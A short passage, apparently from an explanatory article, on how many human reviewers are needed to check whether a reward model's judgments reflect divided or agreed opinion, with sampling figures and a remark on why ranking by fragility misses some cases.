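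One reviewer per judgment cannot distinguish the columns, and five are unreliable. If people are evenly divided, five random reviewers will split 4 to 1 or more lopsidedly 38 percent of the time. Ten reviewers will split at least 8 to 2 only 11 percent of the time if people are evenly divided, but will favour the majority view by at least that margin 93 percent of the time if nine out of ten people agree. Getting ten opinions on each of the 100 fragile judgments in the opening example would take 1,000 reviews instead of 100.

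Ranking by fragility only brings up cases from the top row. If a reward model confidently gives the majority's answer to a question that divides people, that judgment will look stable, and reviewers will see it only if the developer also gives them a random sample of stable judgments.
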